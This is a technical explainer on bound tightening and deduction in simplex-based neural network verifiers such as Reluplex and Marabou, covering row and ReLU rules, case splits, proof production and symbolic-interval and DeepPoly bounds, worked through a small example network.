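# Bound tightening and deduction in simplex-based neural network verifiers

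## Neuron bounds and why the solver needs them

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network never behaves in a specified bad way, or finding an input on which it does. Testing can only do the second, because a network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many possible inputs. The verifiers Reluplex and Marabou combine the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities, with a search over the nonlinear parts of the network. This search can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In practice, its size depends heavily on each neuron's bounds, which are the lower and upper limits on its value.

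### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes its pre-activation value by adding a constant to a weighted sum of values from earlier layers. An activation function then turns this into the post-activation value, which goes on to the next layer. The usual activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It has two linear pieces, called phases. In the active phase (x ≥ 0) the output equals the input, and in the inactive phase (x ≤ 0) the output is zero. All other operations in a ReLU network are linear.

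A query consists of a network, an input region and an output constraint that describes bad behaviour. The solver decides whether any input in the region produces an output that satisfies the constraint. SAT means that such an input exists, and the solver returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) illustrates a typical query, which takes an image, lets every pixel vary by at most some small ε, and constrains the output so that a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) took its queries from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose prototype used 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each. One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead.

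Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and computes:

- a = x1 + x2
- b = x1 − x2
- p = x1 + 1
- c = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(p)
- y = ReLU(c)

The query is whether y ≥ 0.5 is possible. At the input (0.5, 0.5), we have a = 1, b = 0 and p = 1.5, so c = −0.5 and y = 0. The output is also 0 at (1, −1). These two results do not rule out an input elsewhere in the square with y ≥ 0.5.

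Considering only a single threshold on a single output loses little generality. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to encode any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs as a few extra layers ending in one output, whose sign determines whether the property holds.

The encoding for a simplex-based solver gives each ReLU two variables, one for its pre-activation value and one for its post-activation value. In the example, the post-activation variables for a, b, p and c are a⁺, b⁺, p⁺ and y. The fourth line above becomes the linear equation c = a⁺ + b⁺ − p⁺, and a separate ReLU constraint, such as a⁺ = max(0, a), links each pair. The example now has ten variables, four linear equations, four ReLU constraints, and the bounds on x1, x2 and y. Because the linear equations are separate from the ReLU constraints,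 the solver can work on the linear part with an efficient method while some pairs temporarily violate their ReLU constraints.

### The tableau

The simplex method keeps the linear equations in a table, the tableau. Each row expresses one variable, a basic variable, as a linear combination of the non-basic ones. In the example a, b, p and c can start as the basic variables. (Strictly, the Reluplex tableau has no room for constants. An auxiliary variable equal to p − x1, with both of its bounds set to 1, carries the constant in the third equation.)

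Alongside the tableau, the method keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds. The method can change a non-basic variable directly and then update the basic variables using their rows. To change a basic variable that lies outside its bounds, it first pivots, swapping that variable with a non-basic one in the same row that still has room to move in the right direction. For instance, pivoting a with x1 turns the first row into x1 = a − x2, and substituting this into the other rows gives b = a − 2·x2 and p = a − x2 + 1. The solutions stay the same, but the new row for b relates it to a, which no equation in the original network did. The search therefore keeps producing new linear relations between neurons.

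This process ends when every variable is within its bounds, in which case the linear part has a solution. It also ends when some basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its row can be changed within its own bounds to correct this. The linear part then has no solution, so neither does the query.

In the first case the ReLU constraints may still fail. Reluplex then repairs a broken pair by changing one of its two variables, which may push another variable out of bounds, and goes back to pivoting. This is sometimes enough to find a valid input. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network with two ReLUs whose input lies in [0, 1] and whose output must lie in [0.5, 1]. Reluplex finds a valid input, 0.5, after three pivots and one ReLU repair.

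### Case splits

Repairs alone are often not enough, because fixing a ReLU can break a bound, and fixing that bound can break the ReLU again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU, and in the ACAS Xu experiments it resorted to a case split when the count reached five. For a ReLU with input a and output a⁺, a case split replaces the problem with two that together cover every solution of the original. One adds a ≥ 0 and a⁺ = a, and the other adds a ≤ 0 and a⁺ = 0.

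Once every ReLU's phase is fixed, the problem is linear and simplex can solve it alone. But n ReLUs with unfixed phases have 2^n possible combinations of phases. For one ACAS Xu network, that is 2^300, or roughly 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that avoids exponential growth on every query.

The splits form a tree. Its root is the original query, and each node, or search state, carries the phases chosen so far and the bounds that hold under them. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, give the standard procedure at a search state:

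1. Tighten the bounds.
2. Solve a relaxed version of the problem, in which linear inequalities stand in for the ReLUs.
3. If the relaxed problem has no solution, close the branch. If it has one that also satisfies the true ReLU constraints, return SAT.
4. Otherwise pick a ReLU and split.

The solver can stop as soon as it finds one SAT leaf, but it must close every branch to return UNSAT. A large search tree is therefore mostly a problem when proving properties, not when refuting them.

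In practice, solvers visit a tiny fraction of the full tree. Katz and colleagues report that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound derivation often eliminated all the rest. Their results table is consistent with this. Across the properties that Reluplex decided, the maximum depth of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, out of a possible 300. The 10% figure is a passing observation rather than the result of comparing runs with and without tightening, so it doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the bounds. Even a shallow tree can be wide, and checking one property on 41 networks still took about 1.5 million splits.

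### Linear programs, integer programs and what an answer is worth

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding real numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints and, usually, maximize or minimize a linear expression. Simplex is the classic method for solving LPs, and LP solvers can handle very large instances. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be integers. A MILP can express a ReLU exactly by using a variable restricted to 0 and 1 to represent its phase. The whole query can then be written as one MILP and given to an off-the-shelf solver.

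This moves the exponential search into the MILP solver, which has to branch on the 0–1 variables. Katz and colleagues gave the commercial solver Gurobi eight simple ACAS Xu queries, each with a four-hour limit. It finished three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, it was fast exactly when it needed no case splits. The approach did better in later experiments. On 990 queries with a one-hour limit, Wu and Zeljić's team solved 673 with a MILP encoding, 463 with a plain search using LPs and case splits, and 730 with the best single version of their own method. All three started with the same neuron bounds.

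A verifier is sound if it answers SAT only when a bad input exists and UNSAT only when none does. It is complete if it can reach one of these answers on every query, given enough time. A bound is sound if every solution of the query satisfies it, however loose it is. A bound that excludes a solution can lead the verifier to answer UNSAT on a SAT query, which gives a false proof of safety.

Bounds alone do not make a verifier complete. If a method shows that y in the example is at most 3, this leaves open whether y ever reaches 0.5. Case splits make the verifier complete, and bounds reduce the number of splits it needs.

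These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but most implementations use floating point. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau if the error exceeded 10^−6, though Katz and colleagues say this safeguard is not a guarantee. Floating-point error is still a problem, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes new rules for checking counterexamples, which require a reference run of the network to violate the property exactly. Outputs that satisfy the constraint only to within 10^−4 go into a separate category and cannot be used to mark another tool's UNSAT answer as wrong.

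### Three uses of a bound

The most direct use of bounds is to fix a ReLU's phase. In the example, the input region alone gives a and b the range [−2, 2] and p the range [0, 2]. Since p is never negative, its ReLU is always active, and the solver can replace the constraint p⁺ = max(0, p) with the equation p⁺ = p. That ReLU is now fixed, so the solver never needs to split on it. The ReLUs on a and b remain unfixed because their ranges contain values on both sides of zero. Fixing the ReLU on p reduces the possible phase combinations of the four ReLUs from 2^4 = 16 to at most 8.

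Each further ReLU that the solver fixes halves the count again. The gain also grows down the tree, because each split adds a bound from which the solver may derive others that fix more ReLUs in that branch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe bound propagation as detecting, at each node, which phases the earlier choices imply and which combinations of choices are infeasible.

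Bounds do something useful even for a ReLU that stays unfixed: they narrow the relaxation. Suppose a ReLU has input x, with lower bound l and upper bound u, and l < 0 < u. Its graph is a bent line, which no set of linear inequalities can describe exactly. The smallest convex region that contains the graph between l and u is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and three inequalities define it:

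- output ≥ 0
- output ≥ x
- output ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

This is the triangle relaxation, also known as the Planet relaxation after the verifier that introduced it. (*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) mistakenly prints the denominator as u + l, which would be zero for the neuron a, where l = −2 and u = 2.) Only the third inequality depends on the bounds. For a it is a⁺ ≤ (a + 2)/2, so at a = 0 the relaxation allows any output up to 1, while the true ReLU gives 0. If the range of a were [−1, 1], the relaxation would allow outputs only up to 0.5 at that point.

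An excess of this kind can determine whether a proof succeeds. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−2, 2]. Their sum s = x1 + x2 lies in [−4, 4]. The output is −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), and the property is that it always exceeds −5. The triangle inequalities give ReLU(s) ≤ (s + 4)/2 and ReLU(−s) ≤ (4 − s)/2. Adding these cancels s and shows that the two ReLUs sum to at most 4. The output is therefore at least −4, so the property holds without a case split.

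Suppose the solver had only the bounds [−8, 8] for s, which are sound but loose. The same addition then gives at most 8, the relaxation allows an output as low as −8, and the solver has to split. A weaker relaxation can have the same effect. As Bunel and colleagues point out, Reluplex used the plain inequality output ≤ u in place of the triangle's sloping edge. On this network, that also gives a lower bound of −8, even with the tighter bounds on s.

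Finally, bounds can expose a contradiction. If the solver derives a lower bound for a variable that is greater than its upper bound, no satisfying assignment exists and the solver closes the branch immediately. In an example from Isac's tutorial, the network's output is the sum of one ReLU's output and twice another's, and the query requires this sum to equal −1. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the sum has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of −1, and the solver can return UNSAT without any pivots.

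Simplex reaches UNSAT if and only if some variable has inconsistent bounds, either in the input or deduced from a row of the tableau, according to slides from a 2022 talk at FMCAD, a conference on formal methods in computer-aided design. Finding such bounds early therefore saves the pivots simplex would have needed to reach the same result. It can also let the solver skip whole branches of the search. Katz and colleagues describe a search eight splits deep in which the contradiction follows from the fifth split alone. The solver can then undo splits eight, seven and six at once, without exploring the other case of each.

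In the example network, the query puts a lower bound of 0.5 on y. Any method that derives an upper bound on y below 0.5 proves the query UNSAT without search. Since y = ReLU(c), whether a method can do this depends on how low an upper bound it can find for c.

### The tools

Reluplex appeared in 2017, built on a modified version of the open-source LP solver GLPK. Marabou followed in 2019 as a re-implementation from scratch with its own simplex engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the version most relevant here, which by default runs a procedure named DeepSoI at each search state, where earlier versions ran Reluplex. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values are from satisfying each ReLU constraint and searches for phases that bring the total to zero, which gives a real counterexample. Marabou 2.0 also carries out case splits purely by changing variable bounds.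 A preprocessing step adds a variable for the difference a⁺ − a, which is never negative. An upper bound of 0 on that variable makes the ReLU active, and an upper bound of 0 on a⁺ makes it inactive. The solver therefore never has to add an equation to the tableau after a split, which by the developers' measurement cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. The Network-level Reasoner is the central component for bounds. It reconstructs the network's layers from the flat collection of constraints that the engine receives, so the solver can derive bounds layer by layer as well as from single constraints. Its seven analyses are interval bound propagation, symbolic bound propagation, DeepPoly/CROWN, LP-based tightening, forward-backward analysis, MILP-based tightening and iterative propagation.

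Marabou came second overall in the 2023 verification competition and first among the tools that run on CPUs. It is not among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, but research on it continues, and the 2026 methods from Shmuel and Katz and from Elsaleh's team are both built inside it. First place in 2026 went to α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds by linear propagation on GPUs and splits the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose to settle the query. For smaller networks, its developers also use a MILP encoding, which they supply with bounds already tightened by the propagation.

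## Bounds from tableau rows and ReLU constraints

Deriving a bound takes the least computation when the verifier considers one constraint at a time. In a linear equation, the bounds on all but one variable imply bounds on the remaining one. Bounds on a ReLU's input likewise imply bounds on its output, and vice versa. Interval propagation applies this reasoning through the network, computing each neuron's bounds only from the bounds on its inputs.

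### Two rules for a row

Take a tableau row v = k₁·w₁ + … + kₙ·wₙ, where v is the basic variable, and write l and u for the current lower and upper bounds. Katz and colleagues give Reluplex two rules for such a row:

- deriveLowerBound: l(v) := Σ kⱼ·l(wⱼ) over the positive kⱼ + Σ kⱼ·u(wⱼ) over the negative kⱼ
- deriveUpperBound: u(v) := Σ kⱼ·u(wⱼ) over the positive kⱼ + Σ kⱼ·l(wⱼ) over the negative kⱼ

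Each rule applies only if the new bound is tighter than the old one. A derived lower bound is valid because the sum cannot be smaller than the sum of its terms' minima. A term with a positive coefficient is smallest when its variable is at its lower bound, and a term with a negative coefficient is smallest when its variable is at its upper bound.

This argument uses only the equation and the bounds, which hold in every solution. It does not depend on the values simplex currently assigns to the variables, which may violate bounds or ReLU constraints. The solver can therefore apply the rules at any point in the search and use each new bound to derive others. A bound derived after a case split may depend on that split, so it is guaranteed only in that search state and the ones below it.

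In the example network, applying the rules to the rows for a, b and p gives the ranges used earlier, [−2, 2] for a and b and [0, 2] for p. All three post-activation values a⁺, b⁺ and p⁺ then lie in [0, 2]. For the row c = a⁺ + b⁺ − p⁺, the rules give:

- lower bound: 0 + 0 − 2 = −2
- upper bound: 2 + 2 − 0 = 4

So interval propagation puts c in [−2, 4] and y in [0, 4]. The query is whether y can reach 0.5, which these bounds do not determine.

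These bounds are also very loose. If a and b are both positive, then c = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − (x1 + 1) = x1 − 1. If only a is positive, c = x2 − 1; if only b is positive, c = −x2 − 1; and if neither is positive, c = −x1 − 1. Each expression lies between −1 and 0 in the region where it applies, so the true range of c is [−1, 0] and y is always 0.

The looseness comes from treating the appearances of x1 in a, b and p as unrelated. For c to equal 4, a⁺ and b⁺ must both be 2, which requires x1 = 1, and p⁺ must be 0, which requires x1 = −1. The values of a⁺ and b⁺ also conflict on x2, since a⁺ = 2 requires x2 = 1 and b⁺ = 2 requires x2 = −1. The row for c doesn't rule this combination out because it contains only a⁺, b⁺ and p⁺.

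The solver can bound any variable in an equation by solving for it. Rewriting the last row as p⁺ = a⁺ + b⁺ − c turns a lower bound on c into an upper bound on p⁺. For instance, if c is at least 3, p⁺ is at most 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Solving for a⁺ instead gives a⁺ = c + p⁺ − b⁺, which is at least 3 + 0 − 2 = 1.

### Passing bounds through a ReLU

The row rules say nothing about how a⁺ depends on a. That takes separate rules, and Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, list five of them:

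| What the solver knows | What it derives |
|---|---|
| l(a) > 0 | a⁺ ≥ l(a) |
| u(a) > 0 | a⁺ ≤ u(a) |
| u(a) ≤ 0 | a⁺ ≤ 0 |
| l(a⁺) > 0 | a ≥ l(a⁺) |
| any u(a⁺) | a ≤ u(a⁺) |

The first three rules derive bounds on a ReLU's output from bounds on its input, and the last two do the reverse. An upper bound on the output always applies to the input too, because a ReLU's input never exceeds its output. A lower bound on the output applies to the input only if it is positive, since an output of 0 is compatible with any input of 0 or less.

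The same information can fix a ReLU's phase as active if l(a) ≥ 0 or l(a⁺) > 0, and as inactive if u(a) ≤ 0 or u(a⁺) = 0. Katz and colleagues state most of these conditions with strict inequalities, but an input bound of exactly 0 is enough, because both phases give the same output at an input of 0. This matters for p, whose lower bound is exactly 0.

An active ReLU becomes an equation, as it did for p earlier. If the ReLU is inactive, a⁺ becomes the constant 0 and drops out of every later equation, while a ≤ 0 remains as an ordinary bound. Fixing a ReLU before the search starts also makes the problem smaller. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou 2.0's preprocessor merges variables it finds to be equal and eliminates constant ones. It keeps a map from old variables to new ones so that it can report a counterexample in terms of the original network.

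Row rules and ReLU rules work best in alternation. Suppose the example query had asked for y ≥ 3 instead of y ≥ 0.5. The derivation would run:

1. y ≥ 3 is positive, so c is active and c ≥ 3.
2. The row for c, solved for each of its other variables, gives p⁺ ≤ 1, a⁺ ≥ 1 and b⁺ ≥ 1.
3. The ReLU rules turn these into p ≤ 1, a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1.
4. From p = x1 + 1, x1 ≤ 0.
5. From a = x1 + x2, x2 ≥ 1 − 0 = 1.
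6. From b = x1 − x2, b ≤ 0 − 1 = −1, which contradicts b ≥ 1.

The solver can answer UNSAT without any pivots or case splits. Repeating the same reasoning enough times refutes every threshold above 2, but at 2 or below it tightens no bounds. For the actual query, c ≥ 0.5 gives p⁺ ≤ 3.5 and a⁺ ≥ −1.5, which are both weaker than the bounds the solver already has.

### Case splits as bound updates

Adding an equation during the search would force Marabou to recompute its tableau from scratch, so Marabou 2.0 gives each ReLU the auxiliary variable described earlier. For the ReLU with input a and output a⁺, this variable is r = a⁺ − a, and r ≥ 0.

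*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the initial upper bound of r as u(a⁺) − l(a). In the example this is 2 − (−2) = 4, but the true maximum of r is 2, reached when a = −2 and a⁺ = 0. The initial bound, too, is loose because it ignores how a and a⁺ are related.

The active case of a split is then a ≥ 0 and r ≤ 0, and the inactive case is a ≤ 0 and a⁺ ≤ 0. To undo a split, the solver only has to restore the old bounds, so it no longer has to save the whole tableau at each split. Wu and colleagues report that this greatly reduces memory use, in addition to the saving of over 50% in the simplex engine's runtime. They do not break that runtime saving down by benchmark.

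This method adds one variable and one row for each unfixed ReLU. Adding an auxiliary variable for all four ReLUs in the example would increase its size from ten variables and four equations to fourteen variables and eight equations. The method also extends to other piecewise-linear functions. For y = max(x1, x2), Marabou adds variables for the two non-negative differences, y − x1 and y − x2, and setting either one's upper bound to 0 selects the corresponding case.

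The encoding also makes it easier for bound tightening to use splits. A row containing r gives a weak bound while r ranges over [0, 4], but a strong one once a split sets r to 0.

### Combined rows

The solver can apply the same two rules to the combined rows that pivoting produces. Such a row may give a tighter bound than the original equations, depending on which terms the substitution cancels and which it introduces.

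After the pivot that swaps a with x1, the row for b is b = a − 2·x2. Its bounds are −2 − 2 = −4 and 2 + 2 = 4, an interval twice as wide as the [−2, 2] from the original row b = x1 − x2. The new row for p, p = a − x2 + 1, gives [−2, 4] instead of [0, 2], which on its own is no longer enough to prove that p is active. These looser intervals don't weaken the existing bounds, because the rules keep whichever bound is tighter.

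Other combinations do better. Let r, s and t be the auxiliary variables for a, b and p. Substituting the equations for all three ReLUs into the row for c gives:

c = x1 − 1 + r + s − t

The variable x2 has cancelled, and x1, which reached c through three neurons, now appears once. At the root of the search, r and s are each at most 4, so this row gives only c ≤ 1 − 1 + 4 + 4 − 0 = 8, which is weaker than the bound of 4 from the original row. But in the branch where a and b are both active, r and s are 0, so the row gives c ≤ 0. This contradicts c ≥ 0.5 and closes the branch.

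The original rows cannot do this. In the same branch, a and b lie in [0, 2], and every equation yields only bounds that the solver already has. The deduction therefore depends on the combined row, which helps only after the splits.

In the first remaining branch, a is inactive, so a⁺ = 0 and c = b⁺ − p⁺. For c to be at least 0.5, b⁺ must be at least 0.5 and p⁺ at most 1.5, so x1 is at most 0.5 and b is at most 1.5. This lowers the upper bound on p⁺ to 1, which lowers the bound on x1 again, and after a few rounds the upper bound on b falls below 0.5, contradicting the lower bound on b⁺. The other branch, where a is active and b is inactive, leads to a contradiction in the same way. Row and ReLU rules therefore prove the example query UNSAT with two case splits, one on a and one on b.

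Marabou can take rows from the original matrix of equations or from the current tableau. It uses the revised simplex method, which stores the original matrix and a factorization of the basis (the square block of columns for the basic variables) instead of the full tableau. If B is the basis, N is the rest of the matrix, and x_B and x_N are the basic and non-basic variables, the equations are B·x_B + N·x_N = 0. Solving for the basic variables gives x_B = −B⁻¹N·x_N, and each line of this is one row of the current tableau.

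Marabou's row tightener can examine the original constraint matrix, whose equations follow the network layer by layer, and tighten every variable in each equation. It can also use the inverted basis B⁻¹ to compute the current combined rows and tighten the basic variables from them. The original equations stay the same throughout the search and take little computation to use. The combined rows change with each pivot, may contain cancellations such as the one above, and take more computation because the solver has to derive them first.

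### What a pass costs

Bounding the basic variable of a row with n terms takes n multiplications and additions in each direction. A single running total is enough to bound every variable in the row, which avoids solving the equation n + 1 times, at about n² operations. *bound analyzer on row* (Nachmanson and Bjorner, 2017), a source file of the general-purpose constraint solver Z3, describes one loop that uses the variables' bounds to push the row's sum down and up at the same time.

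For example, the row for c can be written as a⁺ + b⁺ − p⁺ − c = 0. If c ≥ 0.5, the left side is at most 2 + 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 3.5. Removing the contribution of p⁺, which is 0 here, leaves a maximum of 3.5 for the other terms. Their sum equals p⁺, so p⁺ ≤ 3.5. The same total can be reused to bound the other three variables, so the computation time grows in proportion to the length of the row. Integer programming solvers use the same technique, called activity-based propagation.

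If one variable in a row's equation has no bound in the relevant direction, the total is infinite, and the row can bound only that variable. Missing bounds are common at the start. In the worked example from Katz and colleagues, pre-activation variables begin without bounds in either direction. Bounds then have to propagate from the input region and the output constraint, and a single pass in an unhelpful order may miss many of them.

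In a tableau with m rows and n variables, each row has at most n − m non-basic terms, so a pass over the whole tableau takes at most about m(n − m) operations, and fewer when many coefficients are zero. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers of 50. Without auxiliary variables, its encoding has 610 variables and 305 equations. The original equations contain about 13,000 weights, because each neuron depends only on the layer before it. If pivoting filled the tableau completely, it would contain 305 × 305, or about 93,000, coefficients, about seven times as many.

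One such pass is quick, but a search may involve millions of pivots. Katz and colleagues note that simplex implementations often use bound tightening sparingly for this reason, but argue that in Reluplex, eliminating ReLUs justifies the extra computation. Even so, Reluplex examined the entire tableau only once every few thousand pivots.

### Rounding errors and justified bounds

These derivations assume exact arithmetic. In floating point, each product and sum may be slightly off, and a pivot that divides by a very small number can magnify the error. A bound that is too loose only slows the search, but one that is too tight can exclude a valid solution. For example, if a neuron's true lower bound is −10⁻¹² but the solver computes 0, it fixes the ReLU as active and never checks the inactive case. The error can also spread, since each derived bound is used in later derivations.

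Reluplex's periodic error check only partly addresses this. It inserts the current values of the non-basic variables into the initial equations, recomputes the basic variables, and adds up the differences from their current values. Rebuilding the tableau then repairs the coefficients, but the solver stores the bounds separately, so a bound derived from a faulty row remains wrong.

Proof production deals with the problem differently, by attaching to each bound a justification that a separate program can check. It relies on Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. Isac and colleagues used this form of the lemma in 2022: if a set of equations has no solution within given bounds, then some weighted sum of the equations cannot hold, because its left side is negative for all values within the bounds while its right side is 0. The weights form a vector with one entry per equation,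 which can be checked using only multiplication and addition.

The same idea justifies an individual bound. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) explains that proving a variable is at most some number is equivalent to proving that the equations have no solution in which the variable exceeds that number.

To show a complete justification for the example, here are its equations in the branch where a and b are both active. A variable q, with both bounds equal to 1, carries the constant:

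1. x1 + x2 − a = 0
2. x1 − x2 − b = 0
3. x1 + q − p = 0
4. a⁺ + b⁺ − p⁺ − c = 0
5. a⁺ − a − r = 0
6. b⁺ − b − s = 0
7. p⁺ − p − t = 0

Multiplying the seven equations by the weights (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1) and adding them gives the combined row from before, x1 − q + r + s − t − c = 0. Since x1 ≤ 1, q = 1, r ≤ 0, s ≤ 0 and t ≥ 0, this row implies c ≤ 0. But the query requires c ≥ 0.5, which makes the left side at most −0.5, so the equation cannot hold. A checker that has the seven equations, the bounds and the weights can confirm this without running simplex.

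The solver builds such vectors as it derives bounds. Isac and colleagues distinguish between ground bounds, which come from the query or a case split, and dynamic bounds, which the solver derives. Every ground bound starts with a vector of zeros. When the solver derives a bound from a row, it multiplies the vectors of the bounds it used by their coefficients in that row, adds them up, and then adds the vector that expresses the row itself in terms of the original equations. In their example, x1 ≥ 2 and x2 ≤ 1. The first equation, b1 = x1 − x2, gives b1 ≥ 1 with the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The fourth, f1 = b1, gives f1 ≥ 1 with (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). The second, b2 = −2·f1, then gives b2 ≤ −2 with (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). This last vector translates into b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2, so the checker can obtain the bound directly from the ground bounds on x1 and x2. The bound contradicts b2 ≥ 0, which a split had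 required, so the branch is closed.

Storing one vector for each current bound takes space proportional to the number of variables times the number of equations, regardless of how many derivations the solver performs. The vector that describes a row is easy to find if each original equation has its own extra variable, because that variable's coefficient in a combined row gives the multiple of the equation that was used.

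A vector can prove a tighter bound than the one it was built for. Suppose that in the branch above the solver derives a⁺ ≤ 2, b⁺ ≤ 2 and p⁺ ≥ 0 from the linear equations, and then c ≤ 4 from equation 4. The update rule gives this bound the vector (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1), which proves c ≤ 0. Interval propagation discarded the relation between a, b and p at each step, but adding the equations together restores it.

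ReLU rules need different treatment because no sum of linear equations expresses them. Isac and colleagues store each application of a ReLU rule as a lemma containing the new bound, the rule that produced it, and a vector justifying the bound that the rule started from. If the solver finds that f1 ≤ 5 and concludes that b1 ≤ 5, the lemma for b1 ≤ 5 contains the vector for f1 ≤ 5 and the name of the rule. The new bound then counts as a ground bound in that search state and its descendants.

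Isac and colleagues tested the method in Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which 113 were UNSAT. The resulting proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them. For 97 of the 113 queries, it accepted every leaf. They then passed the rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver of a kind that typically uses exact arithmetic, which showed each one to be UNSAT in under 20 seconds. Marabou's UNSAT results for these leaves were therefore correct, although its proofs of them were faulty. On these networks, at least, rounding errors were rare and did not produce a false proof of safety.

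Recording the proofs increased Marabou's runtime by 5.7% on average. The full overhead is higher, because the experiments were run without the bound-tightening components that could not yet produce justifications. Preprocessing still ran, but before proof production began, so the checker had to accept the resulting bounds without proof.

The proofs are also large, partly because the solver stores a lemma for every ReLU-derived bound, even if the proof doesn't need it. In 2025, Isac and colleagues showed how to remove the unnecessary lemmas. In the weighted sum that closes a branch, a variable with a positive coefficient contributes its upper bound and one with a negative coefficient its lower bound. The algorithm keeps the lemmas used to derive those bounds, along with any lemmas they depend on, and deletes the rest. The best version, which also looks for smaller sets of dependencies, reduced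 proof size by 37% to 82% on average across benchmarks and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's runtime. Many ReLU-derived bounds are therefore not needed for the final contradiction, although the solver cannot tell in advance which ones will be. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) still names memory use and disabled optimizations as the two ways producing proofs limits the size of network that a verifier can handle.

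## Symbolic intervals and DeepPoly back-substitution

Interval propagation gave c an upper bound of 4 in the running example because it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, and these bounds do not reflect that a⁺, b⁺ and p⁺ all depend on x1. A verifier can preserve such relations by storing each neuron as a linear expression in the network's inputs and computing numeric bounds only when it needs them. Terms that several neurons share can then cancel before the verifier computes the bounds.

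### Symbolic intervals

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, a verifier that works this way. The paper's example network has two inputs, a distance g in [4, 6] and an angle h in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2g + 3h and g + h, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval propagation gives the hidden neurons the ranges [11, 27] and [5, 11], so it bounds the output by [0, 22]. But both neurons are always positive, so their ReLUs change nothing and the output is g + 2h, which lies in [6, 16]. This range proves that the output stays below 20, which the interval bounds could not do.

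In general, ReluVal keeps two expressions per neuron, one that bounds it from below and one from above. In a linear layer, a neuron's upper expression combines the upper expressions of sources with positive weights and the lower expressions of sources with negative weights. At a ReLU there are three cases:

- If the lower expression is never negative in the input region, the ReLU is active and both expressions pass through unchanged.
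- If the upper expression is never positive, the ReLU is inactive and both become 0.
- Otherwise the ReLU is unfixed. The lower expression becomes 0. The upper expression becomes a constant, its own maximum, unless it is positive throughout the region.

The third case discards the information that the method is meant to keep. In the running example, a and b are unfixed, so a⁺ and b⁺ each get the constant bounds 0 and 2. Only p keeps its expression, x1 + 1. The upper expression for c is then 2 + 2 − (x1 + 1) = 3 − x1, with a maximum of 4, and the lower expression is 0 + 0 − (x1 + 1), with a minimum of −2. The resulting interval, [−2, 4], is the same as for plain intervals because the bounds for a⁺ and b⁺ contain no x1 term to cancel the one in p.

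Symbolic intervals do much better once the phases are fixed. In the branch where a and b are both active, x2 cancels and c becomes x1 − 1, which is at most 0, contradicting c ≥ 0.5. The combined tableau row closed this branch through the same cancellation. But the tableau may not contain a useful combined row, depending on the pivots made so far, whereas symbolic propagation always finds this cancellation by following the layers.

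Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals reduced the error in the estimated output range by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. ReluVal was also 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, and within four hours it proved a property that Reluplex had left undecided after five days. Part of this speed comes from repeatedly bisecting the input region and checking the pieces in parallel, which suits ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs.

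### Two lines per ReLU

DeepPoly and CROWN replace the constants for an unfixed ReLU with linear bounds. DeepPoly comes from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, and CROWN from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. On ReLU networks they amount to the same analysis. For a ReLU with input x and bounds l < 0 < u, they use:

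- upper line: output ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)
- lower line: output ≥ αx, for some slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The other two edges are the lower lines with slopes 0 and 1, and DeepPoly keeps only one of them. Keeping both would give two choices per ReLU, so a neuron that adds up n unfixed ReLUs could have 2^n lower bounds, and the number would grow again at the next layer. Singh and colleagues exclude the second line to avoid this growth.

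DeepPoly and CROWN both choose the slope that leaves the smaller area between the two lines. That area is u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for slope 1, so slope 1 leaves less when u > −l. For a and b in the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so both areas are 4, twice the area of the full triangle. When the areas are equal, DeepPoly uses slope 0 and CROWN uses slope 1.

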